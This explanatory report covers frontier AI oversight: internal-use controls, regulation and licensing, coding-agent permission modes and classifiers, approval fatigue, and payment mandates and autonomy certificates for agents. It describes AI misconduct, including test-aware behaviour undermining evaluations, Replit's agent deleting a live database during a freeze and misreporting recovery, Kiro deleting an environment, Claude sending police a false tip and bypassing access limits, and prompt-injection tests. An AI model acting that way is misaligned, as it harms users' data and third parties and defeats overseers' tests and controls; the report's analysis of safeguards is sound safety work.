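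Separate rules are also harder to apply consistently. Constantin reports that one group of Anthropic's contractors worked for a time without a standard safeguard.

### Agents inside the company

A frontier company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Agents running on the model can write the software that trains the next model and help analyse that next model's safety tests. If they sabotaged this work, they could compromise later models and the evidence about their safety. According to Anthropic's policy, this kind of internal use is where misaligned AI is most likely to matter in the near term.

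Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment and two kinds of control after it. Some monitoring examines an agent's work once it is done. Other controls, including isolated test environments, reviews of proposed code changes, and software that blocks dangerous commands, can stop an action. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds completes 360 steps in an hour, so an alarm that comes after an hour may help staff repair the damage but can't prevent it. Irreversible actions therefore need a control that works in advance.

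OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. The order is sensible, since a model's first users are staff who mostly want it to work. But staff tend to give it access to more valuable systems than a customer would.

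The public learns about internal use late, if at all. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it can use the model during that time. An outside review of the company's main risk report is required only in limited cases. One is when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review.

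Both companies have begun to bring in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), and sets rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, and wants them to have access like an employee's. Such assessors can see much more than a reader of a risk report, but under the companies' frameworks, the companies themselves still decide whether to deploy.

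Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The report relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

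An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded directly to the proposal for internal use, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

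Anonymous accounts can't establish how dangerous the models are, but the companies' own decisions suggest that the worry is serious. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and testing of its strongest models while it improved safety and security.

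These pauses restrict different things. If a company stops releasing a model, outsiders can't misuse it, but the company's own agents may keep all their authority. If it stops training and evaluation, it also delays the next model. An internal-only policy would make sense if the main danger were criminal customers. It would do little about a model that deceives its developers, and fewer people outside the company would be able to notice the deception.

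Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve its alignment work.

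The waiting period is unusual because it restricts what a model may do inside the company, whatever the model's risk rating. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research for about 12% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out for 50% to 75%. The previous model could continue the work, so research would slow by less than these figures suggest. The main benefit is time to test the new model before it influences its successor, and two weeks is short for that. OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to confirming it.

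### What the outside rules can stop

GovAI notes that California and the EU both built on the companies' frameworks when they wrote their rules. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the legal requirements in both places.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

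SB 53 covers internal use. A developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous internal model that the public has never heard of, but they would have to rely on the developer's own assessment.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess the most serious risks, decide whether they are acceptable before proceeding, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The companies set the criteria for an acceptable risk, as they do under their own frameworks, but they must justify those criteria to the office.

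The EU AI Act has more force than the code. It doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, fine companies, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. The Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on that market, so most of them could fail to cover a model that an American company uses only internally.

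The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so it can't give an official the power to hold back a model. According to Amodei, the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

| Rule | What the company must do | Can an authority refuse a release in advance? | Can an authority stop a model later? |
|---|---|---|---|
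| California's SB 53 | Publish its framework and model reports; report incidents and internal risks | No | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks; report to the AI Office | No | Yes, within the EU |
| White House accord | Nothing compulsory; it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators | No | No |

None of these rules makes a company wait for an official's approval the way a driverless-car permit does. An unfavourable report from an embedded evaluator might embarrass a company or worry its investors, but the company could still release the model.

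### The case for a licence

The companies' own frameworks contain a strong argument for licensing. Anthropic declines to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own because a less careful rival could overtake it, and OpenAI keeps the right to relax its safeguards for a similar reason. A regulator that could hold back every company's model would remove much of that pressure. Anthropic concludes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

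Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to this in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. The Decoder reports that he called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model, much as the FAA can with an aircraft. His November essay adds embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to slow the frontier as a whole.

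OpenAI's proposals cover training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documents before they continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that engineers didn't expect. It has since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't yet specify the limits or how a company would pass them.

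In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a certification process that would keep up with the technology and, eventually, an international standards body. Brinsa quotes his condition that the process be proportionate to the risks "as we see it", and objects that this wording would let whoever "we" are decide which evidence counts.

Brinsa's example is a disagreement about the Mythos 5 tests. Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack, and Anthropic and the UK institute each replayed the situation. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and newer models 0% to 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that this was because the newer models had recognised a test. The institute thought the reason was unclear, since the newer models talked about being tested far more often than Mythos 5 did.

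A simple calculation shows why this matters for a certificate. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and let s be the share of test runs in which it does suspect one. If it attacks in a share u of the remaining runs, testers will observe a rate of

(1 − s) × u

With s at 90% and u at 50%, the observed rate is 5%, well within the range that Anthropic reported. In real use, where the model had less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 50%. A model that had become safer, and attacked in 5% of all situations, would produce the same test result. More replays of the same kind would measure the 5% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation was right. Evidence from ordinary use would help, as would tests that the model couldn't distinguish from ordinary use.

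Certification needs specific requirements. The main technical objection to certifying frontier models now is that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic concedes in its policy. A frontier licence would therefore depend heavily on an official's judgement, as California's test of "unreasonable risk" does.

That objection applies more to relying on a certificate than to giving someone the power to refuse. If the evidence is ambiguous, somebody still has to decide, and at present the company with money at stake does. The independent evaluator may not see the model. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK institute access, for reasons the company hasn't explained. A licensing law could at least require such access.

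Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Compulsory tests could favour companies that can afford large compliance teams, although a law could exempt smaller developers whose models are far from the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when the company calling for a slowdown is ahead of its competitors. His objection supports public regulation over a private agreement among the leading companies.

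Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice badly inadequate for superhuman AI. If so, a licence based on current practice could give official approval to precautions that don't work. Amodei would limit this danger by keeping companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even when they have complied with the law, and by letting states set stricter rules. Mowshowitz supports both ideas. However, liability is a weak remedy for a catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage.

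A regulator would also need people who understand the models. The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX but knew too little about MCAS to use that power well. Frontier companies can pay these people far more than a government agency can, and a model's abilities can change within weeks. Embedded evaluators might help if they reported to the regulator and could delay a deployment while officials investigated a concern.

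If the law required a licence only for public release, a company could train a model that failed every test and still use thousands of copies of it to develop the next one. Aviation regulators approve aircraft and airlines separately, and a frontier AI law could similarly require separate permissions for training, internal use and public release. A model might then be approved to help staff write code under review but not to run experiments alone. Brinsa would go further and tie each approval to a specific combination of model, permitted actions and controls, so connecting an approved model to a production database would require the approval to be reconsidered.

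## Agents in use: permission settings, spending limits and incidents

After a company releases a model, its customers decide most of what an agent built on it may do. With one setting, a programmer can make a coding agent ask before every command or let it run unattended for hours. The vendor's certificates don't record which option the programmer chose.

### One command in two products

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project's history, and the agent tries a force-push, which replaces the team's shared copy of the code with the agent's version. If a colleague has added work in the meantime, the force-push can erase that work from the shared copy.

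Claude Code checks each command in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation. It first applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written to allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. A deny rule stops the command in every permission mode. If no rule applies, the outcome depends on the mode. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, it lets the agent read files and edit the project with few checks, and sends most other actions to a classifier, a second model that reviews each action before it runs.

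In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks force-pushes by default. The user can lift the block, but has to name the branch (the line of work) that the push would overwrite, because "you can force-push" is too vague. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of web pages or the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

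Claude Code also has a sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits what a running command can reach. A sandboxed command has no network access by default. The agent lists the servers the command needs, and the classifier reviews the list. If the list is approved, only that command can connect to those servers.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and the operating system typically confines the agent to the current project. A force-push needs the network, so it can't run inside the sandbox. A separate setting, the approval policy, determines whether Codex asks for permission to act outside the sandbox. These requests go to the user by default, but the user can send eligible ones to a reviewing agent instead. OpenAI keeps the two agents separate because the working agent is optimised to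 finish the task, which creates pressure to treat the sandbox boundary as an obstacle.

| Setting | What happens to the force-push |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | The user gets a prompt |
| Claude Code, auto | The classifier blocks it unless the user has clearly approved it |
| Claude Code, "don't ask" | Claude Code refuses it unless a rule allows it |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | It normally runs, unless a rule forbids it |
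| Codex, "on request" | The user or the reviewing agent decides |
| Codex, "never ask", in the default sandbox | It fails because there is no network |
| Codex, full access | It runs |

Codex's automatic review covers only requests to act outside the sandbox, so harmful commands that can run inside it are not reviewed. Claude Code's classifier checks more of the agent's actions, but it is a model and can misclassify any of them.

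The programmer could also tell the agent not to push. Claude Code's classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block, but it looks for the instruction in the conversation at each check, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee. But a deny rule matches the command as written, so it may miss a push that the agent writes another way. Protection on the server that holds the shared code is stronger, because the server rejects the push whoever sends it and however the command is written.

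An administrator can limit the permissions that anyone in an organisation can give an agent. OpenAI does this for its own staff, who must run Codex in a sandbox. Its network policy lets the agent reach expected sites, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that sell agents often advertise two kinds of assurance, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. Both concern the vendor.

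SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The auditor might check that departing staff lose their accounts promptly, or that a second engineer reviews changes to the company's software.

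The reports commonly list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as deciding which employees get access. An agent's permission mode is a control of this kind. Two customers can rely on the same report while one requires approval for every command and the other bypasses all permission prompts.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI. To get a certificate, an organisation must show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. It covers how the organisation manages its AI systems, within a stated scope, and doesn't include a test of how often an agent makes errors such as deleting the wrong file.

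Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In August 2026, it started making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions. An auditor could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had assessed the risks of that change, but a bank would have to decide for itself whether auto mode was suitable for its servers. The bank would learn more about that from a week of its own logs than from the certificate.

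### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were also choosing to delegate more. The study also found that experienced users use automatic approval more and interrupt more.

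Capability tests give much higher figures. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure measures the difficulty of the task, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent runs. Still, Anthropic concludes from several measures that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

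The study also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that outside companies had built on Claude. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions in the simplest work but 67% in complex work, where mistakes are harder to spot. Claude classified the actions itself, and some of them may have been simulations.

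In later figures, some users had given up step-by-step approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode. By June, nearly half of active users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review than in manual mode. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests.

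### Trust or inattention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This may be because most of the commands are harmless and users have good reason to trust the agent, or because they have stopped reading the prompts.

The approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands a reviewer catches. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous command would refuse 0.1% of prompts for that reason, and one who catches a seventh of them would refuse about 0.014%. Their approval rates would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and any difference in how often they refused harmless commands would hide it.

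Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Trust in the agent can't easily explain why testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and the decline over a session looks like fatigue. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers protecting their own data may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result.

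The same people might have been more careful if they had been asked a better question. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also gives them something worth reading. This rejection rate and the higher interruption rate among experienced users suggest that many people still supervise the agent while paying little attention to individual prompts. A manual approval setting therefore makes human control look greater than it is.

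Keeping the human reviewer alongside the classifier would have added very little in this experiment. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

Auto mode does less well against the mistakes agents make on their own. Anthropic earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who already reviews every command carefully might be worse off with auto mode.

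Evidence from ordinary use points the other way, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the 720 attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.4%, but if the repeats mostly duplicate one another, the bound is closer to 3/72, or 4%. The test also provides little evidence of how much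 the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review, though OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

These results are a good reason to prefer automatic review to routinely clicking through permission prompts. They don't show that automatic review is enough for work where one mistake would be very damaging, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety".

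### Three incidents

In each of these incidents, an agent had access that its users or operators hadn't meant it to use in that way.

| | Replit | Amazon's Kiro | The police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had been assured | The vendor's security controls | The cloud company's security and AI management | The model's risk of causing a catastrophe |
| What was permitted | Work on an application, with no changes during a freeze | Whatever the engineer's account could do | Tasks on random web pages, with some actions forbidden |
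| What enforced the limit | Instructions in a chat | Access controls, set too broadly | Written instructions |
| What changed afterwards | Separate test and live databases | A second person reviews access to live systems | No live internet in internal tests |

Replit runs a service that builds and hosts software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

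Lemkin posted the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had panicked. An explanation that a language model produces on request isn't a reliable record of the cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked.

The freeze was only a message in the conversation and didn't change the agent's access to the database. Replit advertises a SOC 2 report to business customers, but Lemkin couldn't learn from a report on the company's controls whether the agent obeys a freeze. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separation is a much better safeguard than a firmer instruction, because an agent that ignores a freeze can then destroy only test data.

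The Kiro incident is harder to judge because the accounts conflict. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the event affected only a cost-tracking service in one region.

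Both accounts can be true. The role allowed the deletion and, if the report is right, Kiro chose to carry it out. As Amazon says, a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. But an engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault may not expect it to delete anything, whereas one who types a deletion command knows it is a deletion. The public accounts don't establish whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion.

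The Financial Times article, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes employees who said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, though they normally would have. Amazon responded that its Kiro tool requests authorisation by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Such a request is a weak safeguard if the engineer who receives it can approve anything alone.

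Employees also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. The Decoder reports a narrower statement from Amazon, that the incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Those statements are compatible if the incident hit an internal system or another part of Amazon.

Amazon responded to the incident by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This change to permissions would help prevent careless actions by engineers as well as agents, so it is useful however much Kiro was to blame. AWS has had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since 2024, but that audit could not reasonably be expected to catch one engineer's excessive access.

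The third incident happened on 18 July 2026, during one of Anthropic's own tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a task Anthropic described as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled out the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which claimed a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

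According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had told the agent not to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. Treating a false murder tip as destructive would have required the agent to judge its effects on an investigation. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later.

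Adding "don't submit forms" to the list would have been sensible but might not have been enough. Fortune reports that in a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

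A technical limit would have been more dependable. Most web forms send their contents with a different type of request from the one that fetches a page, so a filter between the agent and the internet could have let the agent read pages while blocking nearly all submissions. Anthropic could also have tested the agent on copies of websites, where filling in forms would do no harm. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

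### A signed mandate for each purchase

Payment companies are building a stricter arrangement for shopping agents, in which proving an agent's identity doesn't give it permission to spend. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a shop check a digital signature to confirm that a request comes from an agent Visa recognises. The signature helps the shop tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, but doesn't show what the customer wants to buy.

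Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates to record what a user has authorised. Suppose a user wants running shoes for up to $120 and will be away when the agent finds them. The user signs an intent mandate that states the purpose, the price limit and when the permission expires. The agent then finds a pair, and the shop commits to an exact item and price. A user who is present can instead sign for that exact purchase. The card network and the bank also receive a record that an agent was involved.

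If the mandate expires on Friday, the agent can buy a $119 pair on Thursday. A $135 pair would exceed the spending limit, and a $119 pair on Saturday would be too late. Someone other than the agent can check both the amount and the date, so these limits hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent. The purpose is harder to check. "Running shoes" would cover a pair in the wrong size that the shop won't take back, unless the mandate also specifies the size and requires a refundable purchase.

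OpenAI and the payment company Stripe use a similar limit in their Agentic Commerce Protocol. The agent gets a payment token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, so it never needs the user's card number.

The amount should be a total. A mandate that allowed any number of $120 purchases for a week would let a faulty agent that bought one pair an hour spend

24 × 7 × $120 = $20,160

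before it expired. With a total of $120, the most the user could lose is $120, however badly the agent behaves.

| Question | A coding agent | An agent with a payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding? | Auditors, about the vendor; the vendor, about its automatic reviewer | The payment network, about the agent's identity |
| Who grants the permission? | The user, within any limits an administrator sets | The user, by signing the mandate |
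| What evidence links the two? | None required; users rely on experience and the vendor's tests | None about the agent's judgement; the mandate limits the loss instead |
| What happens when the system or its use changes? | An update can change the default mode | A higher price or a new purpose needs a new mandate |
| Who can withdraw the permission? | The user or administrator; Anthropic can also turn off auto mode remotely | The user; otherwise it expires |

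Users could sign mandates as carelessly as they approve commands, and a signature doesn't prove that they read the terms, only that someone used the right key. But a mandate covers a whole purchase, so it is more like a plan, which users often reject, than like the small prompts they nearly always approve. A shopper who signs one mandate a week is more likely to notice an extra zero in the price than a programmer is to notice a mistake in the fiftieth prompt of the day.

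The retailer with the refund agent could use the same idea. A clerk would sign for each refund above $100, naming the customer, the amount and a deadline, and the payment service would reject any refund above that limit without a valid signature. If someone outside the manager's team controlled that check, the manager could no longer let the agent pay $5,000 without a clerk's approval just by changing two settings.

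## Proposals to tie an AI agent's authority to current evidence

A payment mandate limits how much an agent can spend, regardless of how well it shops. Several recent proposals would instead make an agent's authority depend on evidence of its performance, and some would reduce that authority when the evidence no longer applies. ExxonMobil has applied one of these schemes to its own software. The others are small prototypes or have not been built.

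### A certificate for an agent's level of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. Their five levels are based on the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

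| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and does the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work; the user can edit anything or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the work and asks for the user's views; the user can comment or pause it |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, except when it needs something like a password or approval for a consequential action |
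| 5 | Observer | Works alone; the user can only read the log or switch it off |

The model, tools and computer are the same in every row, so the level is a design choice and doesn't measure ability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could have a high level if it worked through thousands of sums unattended.

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. An autonomy case resembles a safety case, but it concerns how much the agent involves its user. The outside body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate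 in the agent's metadata.

A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that edits databases creates new situations in which the agent may need to ask for approval. The developer would then have to reapply, though the outside body could review a minor update more quickly.

The certificate would record a limit on behaviour. If the refund agent had a Level 4 certificate, the retailer would know that the agent had asked for approval of consequential payments when tested. The certificate wouldn't show that the agent proposes the right refunds, and it wouldn't oblige the retailer to let the agent work at Level 4. An outside tester has no authority over the retailer's money, so the retailer or a law would have to make the certified level binding, even though Feng and colleagues write of the level at which an agent "is permitted to operate".

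A lower level of autonomy may not be much safer. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that fails unless a user approves a step. A company's safety framework might treat the first as more dangerous, but the risks are similar if the user can approve the step with one click.

A proposed "assisted evaluation" determines an agent's level by how much human help it needs to reach a required success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches that rate, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise a person helps a little more in each round, at first only by approving or rejecting what the agent proposes.

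This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is about whether the agent will stop and ask. With a 90% threshold, an agent that succeeds at 85% of tasks alone and 92% when a person approves its main steps would be Level 4. In the tasks it failed alone, though, it may have deleted files without asking anyone, so a reckless agent could get a reassuringly low level just because it is incompetent. If the tester lowered the threshold to 80%, the same agent would be Level 5. A certifier would need a different test that gives the agent chances to skip approval and counts how often it does so.

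### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at ExxonMobil's technology and engineering company, object that autonomy levels based on the user's role include no procedure for assessing capability or consequences. They rate allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) separately from capability (C1 to C5).

| Level | Allowed autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person starts each task and corrects any errors | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called |
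| 2 | The agent advises and people act | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | The agent acts under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person has defined |
| 4 | People set the goal and limits but don't approve each step | Plans and completes an open-ended job, given only a goal |
| 5 | The organisation sets policy and the agent decides within it | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts |

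Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which caps the allowed level, so a C3 system can get A3 at most. They then use the company's existing questionnaire to judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse that harm and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

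One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent calls one specialist agent to find the gap, another to work out the cause from the logs, and a third to run a repair job. Each specialist is rated C3, but the system as a whole is rated C4 because together they can plan and complete a multi-stage job.

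ExxonMobil runs the agent at A3, and a person approves consequential repairs. A careless job to fill in missing data (a backfill) could corrupt other data or waste a lot of computing power. The company could lower the agent to A2 without rating its capability again, and the agent would then only recommend repairs. A second system, which advises oil-field engineers, rates C3 but runs at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

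Zheng and colleagues justify A3 for the data agent partly on the grounds that its repairs are reversible. But they also warn that a bad repair could lower data quality without anyone noticing. Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the problem, so the company also has to keep checking finished repairs against the source data.

A3 is also a broad category. It includes both actions that a person approves in advance and unapproved actions that people can reverse or otherwise mitigate. The refund agent would be at A3 with a clerk approving every payment, and it might still be at A3 without the clerk if the retailer could reliably recover mistaken payments. The level alone therefore might not have stopped the manager from removing the clerk, so the permission would also need to state the operating limits.

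### Should capability limit permission?

Under ExxonMobil's scheme, a C1 system can't rise above A1, where a person starts every task. This is too strict for simple software with a narrow job. Suppose the retailer has a program that refunds an $8 delivery charge whenever the carrier's records show that a parcel was late. It can't plan or reason, so it is C1. If it handles 1,000 cases a week and gets 2% of them wrong, its mistakes cost

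1,000 × 0.02 × $8 = $160

a week. A C4 agent that handles 1,000 refunds averaging $300, and gets only 0.5% of them wrong, costs

1,000 × 0.005 × $300 = $1,500

a week. The simple program makes four times as many mistakes, but it is much safer to leave alone.

Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tightly limited scope, as do Feng and colleagues. ExxonMobil's table of maximum levels doesn't allow for this, because its levels combine the amount of supervision with the breadth of the job. At A4, nobody approves the agent's steps and the agent also pursues an open-ended goal. The cap is a reasonable limit on breadth, since a C1 program can't pursue an open-ended goal, but it is a bad guide to how closely people need to watch a program that only refunds delivery charges.

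A cap on authority makes more sense when the cap and the authority are measured in the same terms. An airline's approved diversion time, for example, normally can't exceed the aircraft's, and both are in minutes. An agent's authority would similarly be capped by its measured reliability at the particular task. If the evidence supports letting an agent issue refunds of up to $100 unsupervised, that would be its limit, however good it is at planning.

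### Two rules for promotion

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose promoting an agent one skill at a time. The agent first watches people work. It then writes practice drafts, and a person reviews every one. Next it produces work for real use, subject to approval, and finally it acts alone under monitoring.

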